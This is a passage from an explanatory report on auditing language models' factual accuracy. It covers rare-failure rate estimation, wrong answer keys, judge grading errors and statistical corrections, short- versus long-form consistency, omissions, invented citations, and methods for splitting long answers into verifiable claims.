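4. They sample responses from this altered model, and a judge labels them. Each unwanted response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

This is the same correction, applied to possible answers instead of possible questions. It matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate some rates of around one in 10,000.

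Most of these tests involved harmful requests, but Angell and colleagues also measured hallucination, using 20 leading questions and two small open-weight models. Their method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The advantage was smaller than for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) because hallucinations were much more common on these questions.

Each estimate applies to one exact prompt. When Angell and colleagues reworded the harmful requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. A developer who wants to know how often the model makes errors in use therefore still needs a representative set of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) had estimated how often inputs from a given distribution lead to a particular output.

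*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates failure rates using two versions of a model, from before and after training that was meant to make a failure rarer. The method reverses the effect of the training, then goes further in the same direction, until the failure is common enough to measure. It then uses the failure rate at that point, and how quickly the rate is changing, to extrapolate back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, including some rates below one in 10,000. All the tests used versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code.

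Reichherzer and colleagues also tried reweighting, with mixed results. In one coding task, the amplified model wrote none of the faulty programs that the real model had produced during direct counting. Two reweighted estimates were less than 2% of the directly counted rate, while extrapolation was only about 31% too high. When the amplified model reproduced at least 90% of the failures, reweighting was usually more accurate than extrapolation, which overestimated one rate by a factor of five. An auditor can't tell which situation applies without doing the direct count, which takes a lot of computation.

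Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than a second one, and focus increasingly on partly written responses that seem likely to end in the failure. Like the other two methods, this one requires access to the model's internals or word probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

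Applying these methods to factual errors would also require an extremely accurate judge. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, a judge that wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000 produces about ten false alarms for every real failure.

### How a search collects faulty answer keys

The same problem arises at much higher error rates. Suppose 2% of an audit's answer keys are wrong, and the target gets 4% of the other questions wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, 20 have wrong keys. If the target's answers disagree with all 20 of those keys, the audit counts 20 false failures, plus about 39 real errors on the other 980 questions. About a third of the 59 failures are then the auditor's mistakes.

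Bad answer keys account for a larger share of the flagged failures when the model is more accurate. If 2% of the keys are bad, they account for about 9% of the flagged failures when the model's real error rate is 20%, but 67% when it is 1%.

An adaptive search may correct for some wrong answer keys by itself. If only one key is wrong, the target will probably pass the follow-up questions, and the search will move on. But suppose a source gives the wrong founding date for a company, and the auditor relies on that date in the answer keys for ten questions about the company's history. A target that knows the right date may fail all ten, and the auditor will report a convincing failure mode that doesn't exist.

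In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked samples from 15 popular benchmarks on which models already scored well. In most of these benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. In one question, someone has 14 bags of cookies and the task is to say how many bags there are, but the answer key gives 2.

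The remaining failures were real, not noise, and cleaning the data made them easier to see. For instance, when Vendrow and colleagues asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in SimpleQA. They first removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, preferring to keep questions that three leading models had all failed. They then removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%), mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That share is well above the roughly 3% of SimpleQA's answer keys that are probably faulty. Part of the gap arises because the 12% includes ambiguous questions as well as wrong answer keys, but the preference for questions that models had failed may also have contributed.

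Even a correct key can be too strict. Haas and colleagues replaced exact numerical answers with acceptable ranges, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. (The score, F1, combines accuracy and attempted accuracy.)

### What the checks on answer keys cover

Song and colleagues had five students check 1,000 randomly selected SEA questions by comparing each answer key with the Wikipedia paragraph that GPT-4o had used to write the question. Every key passed, which shows that GPT-4o rarely or never misread its source. The students didn't check whether the paragraph was true or up to date, or whether the question had only one right answer for someone who couldn't see the paragraph.

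Suppose a paragraph says that a football club moved to a new ground in 1923, and GPT-4o generates a question about when the club moved. The answer key, 1923, matches the source. But if the club also moved in 1957, the audit counts a failure when the tested model answers 1957, even though that answer is correct. SEA's multiple-choice format makes this less likely, as long as 1957 isn't among the options.

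Reviewers would learn more from a random sample of the flagged failures, because bad answer keys are concentrated there. Ideally, they would look up each answer independently before seeing the key or the target's reply.

Other models can help decide which answer keys to check first. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got "wrong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of statistical reasoning, rechecked only the questions that no more than one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions in a high-school exam. Both checks miss a bad key if the models give the same wrong answer as the key.

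### Judges that reject correct answers

A judge can also mark a correct answer wrong even when the answer key is right. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people look up the facts behind 400 answers to trivia questions from an existing dataset. They estimate that about 30% of the answers the dataset marked incorrect were factually correct, but only about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. In an earlier set of 624 answers, a language model that graded using only the reference answers rejected 66 correct answers and accepted 5 incorrect ones.

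Legal questions gave similar results. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a language model's grades for GPT-4o's answers with human ratings:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. But it marked 37.9% of answers incorrect, and about 28% of those (10.8/37.9) were correct. The judge rejected some of these correct answers for not being specific enough.

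These errors matter more in an adaptive audit than on an ordinary benchmark, because the auditor follows up on the answers that its judge rejects. Even if a judge is accurate overall, many of the answers it rejects can be correct. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was 92% accurate on short answers. If such a judge were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and the target got 96% of questions right, about two-thirds of the answers it rejected would be correct.

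Haas and colleagues looked for replies that SimpleQA's judge graded inconsistently. These included correct answers with extra information and numbers that were only approximately right, such as 180 stars classified per hour when the reference answer was 200. The judge was also inconsistent about whether a heavily hedged reply counted as an attempt. Clearer grading instructions can settle some of these cases, but only if the auditor decides in advance how much precision each question requires.

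Adding a second judge removes only some errors, because both judges can make the same ones. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. Each rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, but about 5% of answers that people had labelled simply correct.

Feng and colleagues had more success with outside evidence. Their grader accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against facts retrieved using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. On new data, its average error on correct answers was 0.082 (on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.198 for a judge that saw only the references. It was somewhat more lenient towards wrong answers, with an average error of 0.073 compared with the judge's 0.027, but an auditor looking for failures may well accept that in return for more accurate grading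 of correct answers.

### Correcting the count with a small verified sample

If people check some of the judge's decisions, the auditor can estimate how far the judge's errors have distorted the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. The judge's score is then

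judge's score = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

and solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the legal questions, the judge's sensitivity is 61.2/72.0 = 85.0% and its specificity is 27.1/28.0 = 96.8%. If the same judge gives another model a score of 80%, that model's corrected accuracy is (0.80 + 0.968 − 1)/(0.850 + 0.968 − 1), or about 94%, so its error rate is about 6% rather than 20%.

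The uncertainty in the corrected figure depends on how many answers people checked. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and corrected its scores using 200 human-checked answers. The corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy. If the judge is poor, however, it may be better to ignore it and estimate accuracy from the human labels alone. Ignoring the judge was better for all seven judges that Lee and colleagues compared on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two replies.

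The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the human-checked answers as on the rest. This assumption is likely to fail if the checked answers come from an ordinary benchmark, because an adaptive search drifts towards questions that the judge is more likely to grade wrongly. The checked answers should therefore come from the search itself. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) leaves error rates that vary between questions to future work. The human labels also have to be reliable, because their errors carry over into the correction, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows.

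An auditor who mainly wants a list of real failures can simply have people check a random sample of the failures the search flags. If it flags 200 and people confirm 70 out of a random 100, about 140 of the 200 are probably real. This estimate leaves out wrong answers that the judge accepted, so it's worth also checking a smaller sample of the accepted answers.

Human reviewers could also concentrate on the cases where the judge is least reliable. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) developed a method that learns which of a judge's decisions are doubtful and sends those to people for review. Their method deals with preferences between two answers, not factual accuracy. Doubtful cases also aren't typical, so the judge's error rate on them doesn't apply to the rest.

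Feng and colleagues dealt with this by combining targeted and random checks. Out of 998 answers, people labelled all 167 on which the new grader disagreed with at least one of three other judges, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831. Each of the 233 counted as about 3.6 answers (831/233) in the final estimates. An adaptive audit needs to weight its questions in the same way. The weighting is straightforward here because Feng and colleagues knew each answer's chance of selection.

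## What tests of single claims miss about longer answers

Short questions are a good way to find gaps in a model's knowledge. SECA's questions also show whether a model's recall depends on the wording, and AdversaRiskQA's show whether it accepts a false premise. Short questions can also distinguish a model that guesses from one that declines to answer, as FACTS Parametric did with o3 and GPT-5.

In a long answer, a model can leave out facts it can't recall, and it may still make mistakes about facts it recalls correctly when asked directly.

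### The same fact, asked alone and with four others

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš asked models for each fact twice, once in its own question and once as part of a longer question. For this test, called SLAQ, they chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half popular and half obscure. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write five short questions about each article and a long question combining all five, for a total of 3,000 facts. One long question, about the Punic Wars, asks when the first war took place, how long the wars lasted, which two powers fought, who the renowned Carthaginian general was and what he crossed Italy with.

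Ul Islam and colleagues checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found problems with 77. The Punic Wars example suggests that some doubtful answer keys may remain. Its key for how long the wars lasted is 43 years, which counts only the years of fighting. A model could reasonably answer 118 years, from 264 to 146 BCE, and be marked wrong in both forms.

The targets were 16 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each fact. Let S be 1 if the model gets a fact right when asked alone and 0 if not, and let L be the same for the long answer. Then

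- short accuracy = average of S
- long accuracy = average of L
- alignment = share of facts for which S = L
- signed alignment = share right in both forms − share wrong in both forms

Alignment compares correctness, not content, so two different wrong dates for the same battle count as aligned.

Most models scored between 30% and 50% in both forms, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model. Signed alignment ranged from −0.01 to −0.51, so every model had more facts wrong in both forms than right in both.

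An illustrative model has an alignment of 0.75, a signed alignment of −0.20 and a short accuracy of 0.42. The shares right in both short and long answers and wrong in both add up to 0.75 and differ by 0.20, so they are 0.275 and 0.475. Subtracting 0.275 from the short accuracy gives a share of 0.145 right only in the short answer, which leaves 0.105 right only in the long one.

| | Right in long answer | Wrong in long answer | Total |
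|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 27.5% | 14.5% | 42% |
| Wrong alone | 10.5% | 47.5% | 58% |
| Total | 38% | 62% | 100% |

The two accuracies are only four points apart, but about 35% of the facts that the model gets right when asked about them separately (14.5/42) are wrong in the long answer. The gap is small because the model also gets some facts right only in the long answer, perhaps because the other parts of the long question provide useful context.

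Signed alignment always equals short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 1 (in the example, 0.42 + 0.38 − 1 = −0.20). A negative value therefore means only that the two accuracies average less than 50%, which is unsurprising for small models when half the questions are obscure. Ul Islam and colleagues call the negative signed alignment their most critical finding and take it as evidence that models fail systematically, but it does not measure consistency.

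Plain alignment is more informative. If the illustrative model's short and long answers were unrelated, they would still align on about 52% of facts, so 75% alignment shows a partial connection.

Some of the misalignment probably comes from the judge, which agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of long ones. If its errors were independent and equally common on right and wrong answers, they would make about 12% of facts look misaligned even for a perfectly consistent model. Correcting for this raises the illustrative model's alignment from 75% to about 83% and lowers the share of facts lost in the long answer from 35% to about 26%. The correction is too large if the judge often makes the same mistake on a fact's short and long answers.

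Ul Islam and colleagues also examined the internals of four small Qwen models, using 240 pairs of short and long answers. They switched off the models' components one at a time to find which ones each answer relied on. The sets of components overlapped a little more when both answers were right than when only one was (0.316 against 0.272, on a scale from 0 to 1). A simple classifier using several such measures could tell the two groups apart about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may help explain how recall works, but an auditor who already has both answers can compare them directly.

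### Why later facts go wrong more often

In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall progressively worse.

Accuracy may also decline because the later questions are harder. o3-mini wrote the five questions from an encyclopedia article, and such articles usually begin with the best-known facts. The paper doesn't report accuracy by position when each question is asked separately, which would show whether the fifth question is also harder on its own. Putting the five parts in random order would be a better test. Omissions may also explain some of the decline, because the judge marks a part wrong if the answer skips it.

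Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four right answers in a row, a model got the next fact right 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones it did so only 24% of the time. Ul Islam and colleagues call this pattern momentum and describe errors as cascading.

Runs like these can occur without any answer affecting the next. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and within a topic each answer is independent of the ones before it. A run of right answers then just means the topic is probably an easier one.

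| Previous answers | Next fact right, SLAQ | Next fact right, two kinds of topic |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 33% |
| Last four right | 57% | 60% |
| Last one right | 45% | 50% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 24% |

The made-up model comes close to SLAQ's results, and SLAQ does mix popular and obscure topics. SLAQ's runs are therefore weak evidence that one error causes another.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested this more directly by planting errors. They had GPT-4o write biographies, altered facts in the first sentence (moving Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, for instance), and had GPT-4o write the rest again. The alterations lowered the share of correct claims in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The share fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and it rose from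 90.8% to 91.2% across all the text after the first sentence. In unaltered biographies, a claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no significant correlation between claims further apart.

A date of birth is easy to ignore, though. If the first sentence had given the wrong profession, GPT-4o might have generated a false career to match.

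Zhao and colleagues found that longer answers were less accurate. Factual precision, the share of claims that evidence supports, was 94.5% in GPT-4o's biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500. They think the main reason is that the model runs out of facts it can reliably produce. GPT-4o's precision was 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their career, but 88.3% when each 400-word answer covered both subjects. By contrast, lengthening an earlier section on a different subject hardly affected the precision of the next one.

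This explanation fits open-ended requests, where the model chooses what to include, better than it fits SLAQ, where the question specifies all five facts.

### How errors add up

Even if every claim is equally reliable, a longer answer is more likely to contain a mistake. If an answer makes n claims, and each has an independent probability p of being right, then

P(no errors) = pⁿ

At 98% accuracy, an answer with 50 claims is entirely correct only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.364).

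| Accuracy per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy per claim is hard to see in a short test, especially if 2% or 3% of the answer keys are wrong. But a 50-claim answer has a 61% chance of having no errors at 99% accuracy, and a 95% chance at 99.9%.

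Errors tend to cluster by topic, as SEA's results suggested, so they aren't fully independent. At 98% accuracy, a 50-claim answer contains one error on average whether or not errors cluster, but clustering changes how many answers are free of errors and how many errors the others contain. The table compares independent errors with two simple forms of clustering.

| How errors occur | Answers without errors | Average errors in the rest |
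|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36% | 1.6 |
| Half of topics at 99.9% accuracy, half at 96.1% | 54% | 2.2 |
| Ten passages of five claims, each passage all right or all wrong | 82% | 5.5 |

An auditor who assumes that errors are independent will therefore usually underestimate both the share of flawless answers and the number of errors in the flawed ones. Zhao and colleagues found a weak correlation between neighbouring claims, which suggests that differences between topics matter more than clustering within an answer, at least for GPT-4o's biographies.

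Real figures for whole answers are hard to compare with this arithmetic. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, GPT-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made 7.2 correct claims per response. If errors were independent, roughly 29% of responses would contain at least one. OpenAI reports that 4.8% of responses contained a major error, but the 4.5% also includes minor errors, so the gap between 29% and 4.8% doesn't show that errors cluster.

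A model can also make fewer errors per claim without producing many more error-free answers. If the error rate per claim falls from 2% to 1.6% but the average answer grows from 50 claims to 60, the share of answers with an error only falls from 64% to 62%. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. According to Karo Zieminski, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the response fell by only 3% because GPT-5.5 puts more facts into each answer. OpenAI measured this on conversations in which users had reported errors, so the results may differ for ordinary conversations.

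### Faults that only a longer text can have

The errors discussed so far are false claims that an auditor could in principle find by checking each sentence on its own. Other faults depend on the rest of the text.

Omission is probably the most important fault that tests of single claims miss. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks how to use ibuprofen for back pain. A reply that gives the right dose but doesn't mention the risk of bleeding could be dangerous even though every claim in it is true. A short question, such as whether the two drugs are safe together, can't reveal this omission because it prompts the model for the missing fact. To measure omissions, an auditor needs a list of what a good answer should contain. In SLAQ, the five parts of each long question serve as this list, but the scores don't separate parts the model skipped from parts it got wrong.

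Claims far apart in a long answer can also contradict each other. A report on a company might give its sales growth as 12% in the summary and 8% six pages later. At least one figure must be wrong, and a reader can tell without looking anything up, which is useful if the true figure isn't public. A test with a single question about the growth rate would miss the contradiction because it gets only one of the two figures.

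Good data on how often a single long text contradicts itself is scarce, but *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined a related problem. For 322 searches about pregnancy and baby care, Google displayed both an AI-written summary and an extract from a web page. The two were inconsistent in 32.3% of cases, sometimes giving different numbers and sometimes opposite yes-or-no answers. These texts came from two systems, so the rate within one model's answer could be much lower.

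An early error may also lead a model to make more false claims to defend it. If it says that 91 is prime, it may go on to say that 91 isn't divisible by 7, although 7 × 13 = 91. The same model might answer correctly if asked only whether 91 is divisible by 7. Earlier work that ul Islam and colleagues cite calls this "snowballing". Zhao and colleagues' planted dates show that snowballing doesn't follow every error. It seems more likely when the model's next step is to justify the wrong claim.

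Invented citations are another weakness that a high score can hide. A reply may correctly explain how a vaccine works and attribute the explanation to a paper that doesn't exist. An auditor who checks only the explanation will pass it. Akari Asai, a researcher who works on AI systems for reviewing scientific literature, found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong, as Human Progress reports. On LongFact, OpenAI found errors in only 0.8% of GPT-5's claims. The questions differed, so the contrast is only a rough one, but a model can clearly be reliable about well-known facts and unreliable about where they come from. (An auditor could also ask for a source with every short answer, so this fault isn't strictly confined to long text.)

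A text can mislead by the way it arranges true statements. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example about a woman called Amy. In the true story, Mike is violent towards her, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event happened, but the new order shifts some of the blame onto Amy.

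Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark of such texts, MontageLie, from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o mini then turned the new sequence into a smooth narrative, adding one event at a time. At the easiest of the four difficulty levels, 80% to 90% of event pairs are in the wrong order, and at the hardest, 5% to 15% are.

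An automatic evaluator has to score the true summary higher than the shuffled one, with the original book or script to check against. Zheng and colleagues report the AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true text outscores a randomly chosen misleading one, so guessing gives 50%. FActScore, a widely used method that checks a text one atomic claim at a time, got 50.45%, and it did no better on the easiest texts than on the hardest. GPT-4o mini, judging each text as a whole, got 64.23%, the highest score among the existing methods.

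A narrative that puts the outing before the violence makes a false claim about which came first. FActScore misses it because its list of separate events doesn't include their order. The evaluators were fairly small models, so a 2026 frontier model might do much better. MontageLie shows that this kind of text can get past a checker, but it doesn't show that language models often write it by accident.

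### Do short tests still predict long answers?

One argument that short tests are enough is that a model that doesn't know when a war ended will also get the date wrong in an essay. SLAQ partly supports this. In the illustrative case, the model got a fact right in the long answer 65% of the time if it had answered the short question correctly, and only 18% of the time if it hadn't. A gap in knowledge found by a short test will therefore probably matter in longer answers that need the missing facts.

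OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 44% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 52% incorrectly. Yet over 90% of the claims in biographies written by GPT-4o were correct. SimpleQA's questions require particular facts that are hard to recall, while a model writing a biography can choose easier ones. Using the 52% figure to predict the error rate in GPT-4o's long answers would therefore greatly overestimate it.

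Short tests can also miss most of an improvement in factual accuracy. The table compares GPT-5-thinking with o3, the model it replaced, using SimpleQA figures from the system card and long-form figures from Weights & Biases' *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*.

| | o3 | GPT-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 54% | 55% |
| SimpleQA, wrong answers | 46% | 40% |
| LongFact, wrong claims about concepts | 4.5% | 0.7% |
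| LongFact, wrong claims about objects | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Biographies, wrong claims | 5.7% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 improved on both kinds of test, but only modestly on SimpleQA, while its error rate in long answers fell by more than four-fifths. OpenAI had specifically trained it to make fewer errors on open-ended questions. It may have learned to leave out details it was unsure of, which would help much less on questions whose answer is one particular detail. On ChatGPT conversations, it made slightly fewer correct claims per response than o3 (7.2 against 7.7), so if it became more selective, users lost few correct facts.

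Work on detecting errors from a model's internal activity also suggests that short answers are an incomplete guide to longer ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to spot invented names, dates and citations. Detectors trained on long answers also worked well on short ones, but detectors trained on short answers were less accurate on long text than those trained on it. This may be partly because the short answers all came from trivia questions, which covered a narrower range of material.

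None of this tests larger models as SLAQ does, by asking for the same facts in both short and long answers. SLAQ stops at 12 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent test of a frontier model. OpenAI's later system cards don't provide one. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, reports slightly fewer factual errors than for GPT-5.5, but again on conversations that users had flagged. Larger models probably lose fewer of the facts they know, given how much their long-form accuracy has improved, but SLAQ's 73% to 78% consistency may not hold for them. Ul Islam and colleagues suggest that this level of consistency is intrinsic to modern language models, a claim that goes well beyond the models they tested.

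The missing experiment would take fairly little work. An auditor who has already run a short test could ask the target the same questions again in groups of five, in random order, and record omissions separately from false statements. If the target gets a fact wrong both times, it probably doesn't know that fact. If it gets the fact right alone but misstates or omits it in the long answer, the short test has overestimated how reliably the target can use what it knows.

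## Splitting a long answer into claims and scoring the whole

Most long answers are partly right and partly wrong, so an auditor can't mark them simply correct or incorrect, as a judge does with a name or a date. The usual solution is to split the answer into atomic claims, have a verifier check each one, and combine the verdicts into a score. But a bad split can make a true sentence look false or hide an error, and some scores reward a model for padding its answers or for saying very little.

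### From a paragraph to a list of claims

Suppose a user asks a target model about Marie Curie, and it replies:

> Marie Curie is one of the most inspiring figures in science. She was born in Warsaw and moved to Paris in 1891. Twelve years later, she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre, and Henri Becquerel. Until 1963, the Warsaw-born physicist was the only woman to have won that prize.

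Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, use a language model that works through a response one sentence at a time. It also sees the user's question and up to two sentences on either side. On the Curie reply, its four steps would go roughly like this:

1. It looks for something that evidence could confirm or refute. The first sentence is an opinion, so it drops out.
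2. It restores the missing context, which researchers call decontextualisation. "She" becomes Marie Curie, "twelve years later" becomes 1903, and "that prize" becomes the Nobel Prize in Physics. If the context doesn't settle what a word refers to, the model has to report this instead of guessing.
3. It notes any relations that the claims must preserve, such as cause, time, comparison or negation. "Until 1963" is the important one here.
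4. It writes out the claims.

The result might be:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie moved to Paris in 1891.
- Marie Curie won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- Pierre Curie won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- Henri Becquerel won a share of the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband.
- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Until 1963, Marie Curie was the only woman to have won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

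Her birthplace appears twice because the last sentence of the reply mentions it again. Merging the duplicates leaves seven claims for the verifier.

The extractor has to preserve the target's mistakes. If the reply had contained "ten years later", the claims should give the year as 1901. A language model used as the extractor might correct the year to 1903, and the error would disappear before anyone checked it.

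### Earlier systems and how finely they split

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) traces this way of checking long answers to FActScore (2023), which splits biographies into short statements with one piece of information each and uses the share that Wikipedia supports as the score. FActScore has no separate step for restoring context to the statements. SAFE (2024) added one, mostly to replace pronouns and other vague references. It searches Google for evidence, though it can miss evidence that exists. The same team released LongFact, whose 2,280 prompts cover a much wider range of subjects. VeriScore (2024) leaves out statements that nobody could check and keeps times and places attached to the claims they belong to.

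Two systems from 2025 focus on extracting claims. Claimify came with three tests for an extractor: the text must support each claim, each claim must make sense alone, and the claims together must cover everything checkable. DnDScore adds just enough detail to show which person or thing a claim is about. Limiting the additions makes sense because each extra detail could be wrong.

These systems split text into very different numbers of claims. Magomere and colleagues ran two of them on the same six sets of text, using the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B. FActScore's instructions produced an average of 22.9 claims per text, and VeriScore's produced 8.3. The finer split led to worse verdicts: FActScore's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the two possible verdicts) was 65.5%, and VeriScore's was 69.8%. Magomere and colleagues then trained their own version of Llama, rewarding splits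 that led a verifier to the right verdict and that satisfied a quality checklist. It averaged 8.1 claims per text and had an F1 score of 71.8%.

One likely reason is that in most of these tests, a single rejected claim was enough to fail the text. A verifier that wrongly rejects 3% of true claims will fail about 22% of entirely correct texts with eight claims (1 − 0.97⁸), but about 50% of those with 23.

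### When a claim loses its condition

A poor extractor might shorten the last claim about Curie to "Marie Curie was the only woman to have won the Nobel Prize in Physics". This is false, because Maria Goeppert Mayer won it in 1963 and several women have won it since. The target then gets an error even though its original sentence was true. An adaptive auditor might waste its next questions on other women in physics, and the target would answer them all correctly.

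Dropping a condition when extracting a claim can also hide an error. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that said the price of gold could drop by 20% to 50% or more if people stopped buying gold as jewellery. SAFE extracted only the claim that the price could drop by that much. A verifier can support this claim with evidence about any large fall in the price, even if the answer was wrong about jewellery.

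Liu and colleagues measured the effect by having people add the missing context to incomplete claims, then running the verifier again. The verdict changed for 24.9% of the corrected claims. Far fewer were supported and many more were contradicted, so on balance the incomplete claims had made the target models look more accurate than they were.

Estimates of how often extraction goes wrong vary a lot. Four annotators checked 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to real users' prompts and found that 12.7% were incomplete. Of these, about half had lost a condition, 38% contained an ambiguous reference, and 6% left out one side of a comparison.

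*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer problems. Two of the researchers checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the response. Another 13 (3.2%) needed the surrounding text to make sense, and the extractor missed only three claims.

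The gap probably comes partly from the newer extractor and partly from the texts, since an answer about the price of gold may depend on "if" clauses, which are rare in a list of facts about a mountain. The standards for calling a claim self-contained may also differ, since Bouchard and colleagues mainly discuss unresolved references such as "he" or "it". The 410 claims come from only 15 responses. Assuming that 97% of claims will be self-contained would be risky in an audit of legal or medical advice, where conditions matter most.

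### Repairing incomplete claims: VeriFact

VeriFact begins with SAFE's claims and tries to repair them before verification:

1. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B) look for incomplete claims. They also look for relations of time or cause that the claims have left out.
2. VeriFact accepts a problem if any of the three models reports it. This produces false alarms, but an unnecessary repair usually does no harm. Together, the models find 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations that people find.
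3. A language model rewrites each incomplete claim and writes a new claim for each missing relation.
4. The verifier searches Google and labels each claim supported, contradicted or undecided.

The table shows the results for extraction. The last column is the share of claims written by human annotators that each system also found.

| Extractor | Incomplete claims | Missing relations per answer | Human-written claims covered |
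|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.4% | 0.86 | 60.0% |
| SAFE | 56.7% | 1.22 | 77.5% |
| VeriFact | 22.5% | 0.76 | 87.1% |
| VeriFact without GPT-4o | 26.3% | 0.76 | 86.4% |

SAFE's 56.7% is much higher than the annotators' 12.7% because Liu and colleagues chose answers that were especially prone to these problems, and because GPT-4o counted the problems. GPT-4o is also one of the three models that VeriFact uses to find problems, with the same instructions, so VeriFact can fix the same problems that the test counts. The last row is reassuring because most of the improvement remains when GPT-4o has no part in the repairs.

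### Partial credit for partly wrong claims: TriQua

Keeping every condition attached creates a different problem. Suppose an answer gives France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding the overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so if only the year is wrong, the whole claim fails. Splitting it up isn't much better, because a bare claim that France has 64.5 million people omits the year and territory the verifier needs to check it.

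TriQua stores the main statement as a triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The verifier sees everything together but names the parts that are wrong. The triple counts as one unit and each qualifier as another, so a claim with m qualifiers has m + 1 units:

TriQua score = supported units / all units, counting repeated units once

The population claim scores 2/3 if only the year is wrong. Counting repeats once matters because splitting can create them. For example, one sentence says that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. TriQua attaches the club to each trophy and gets four units from the sentence's three pieces of information.

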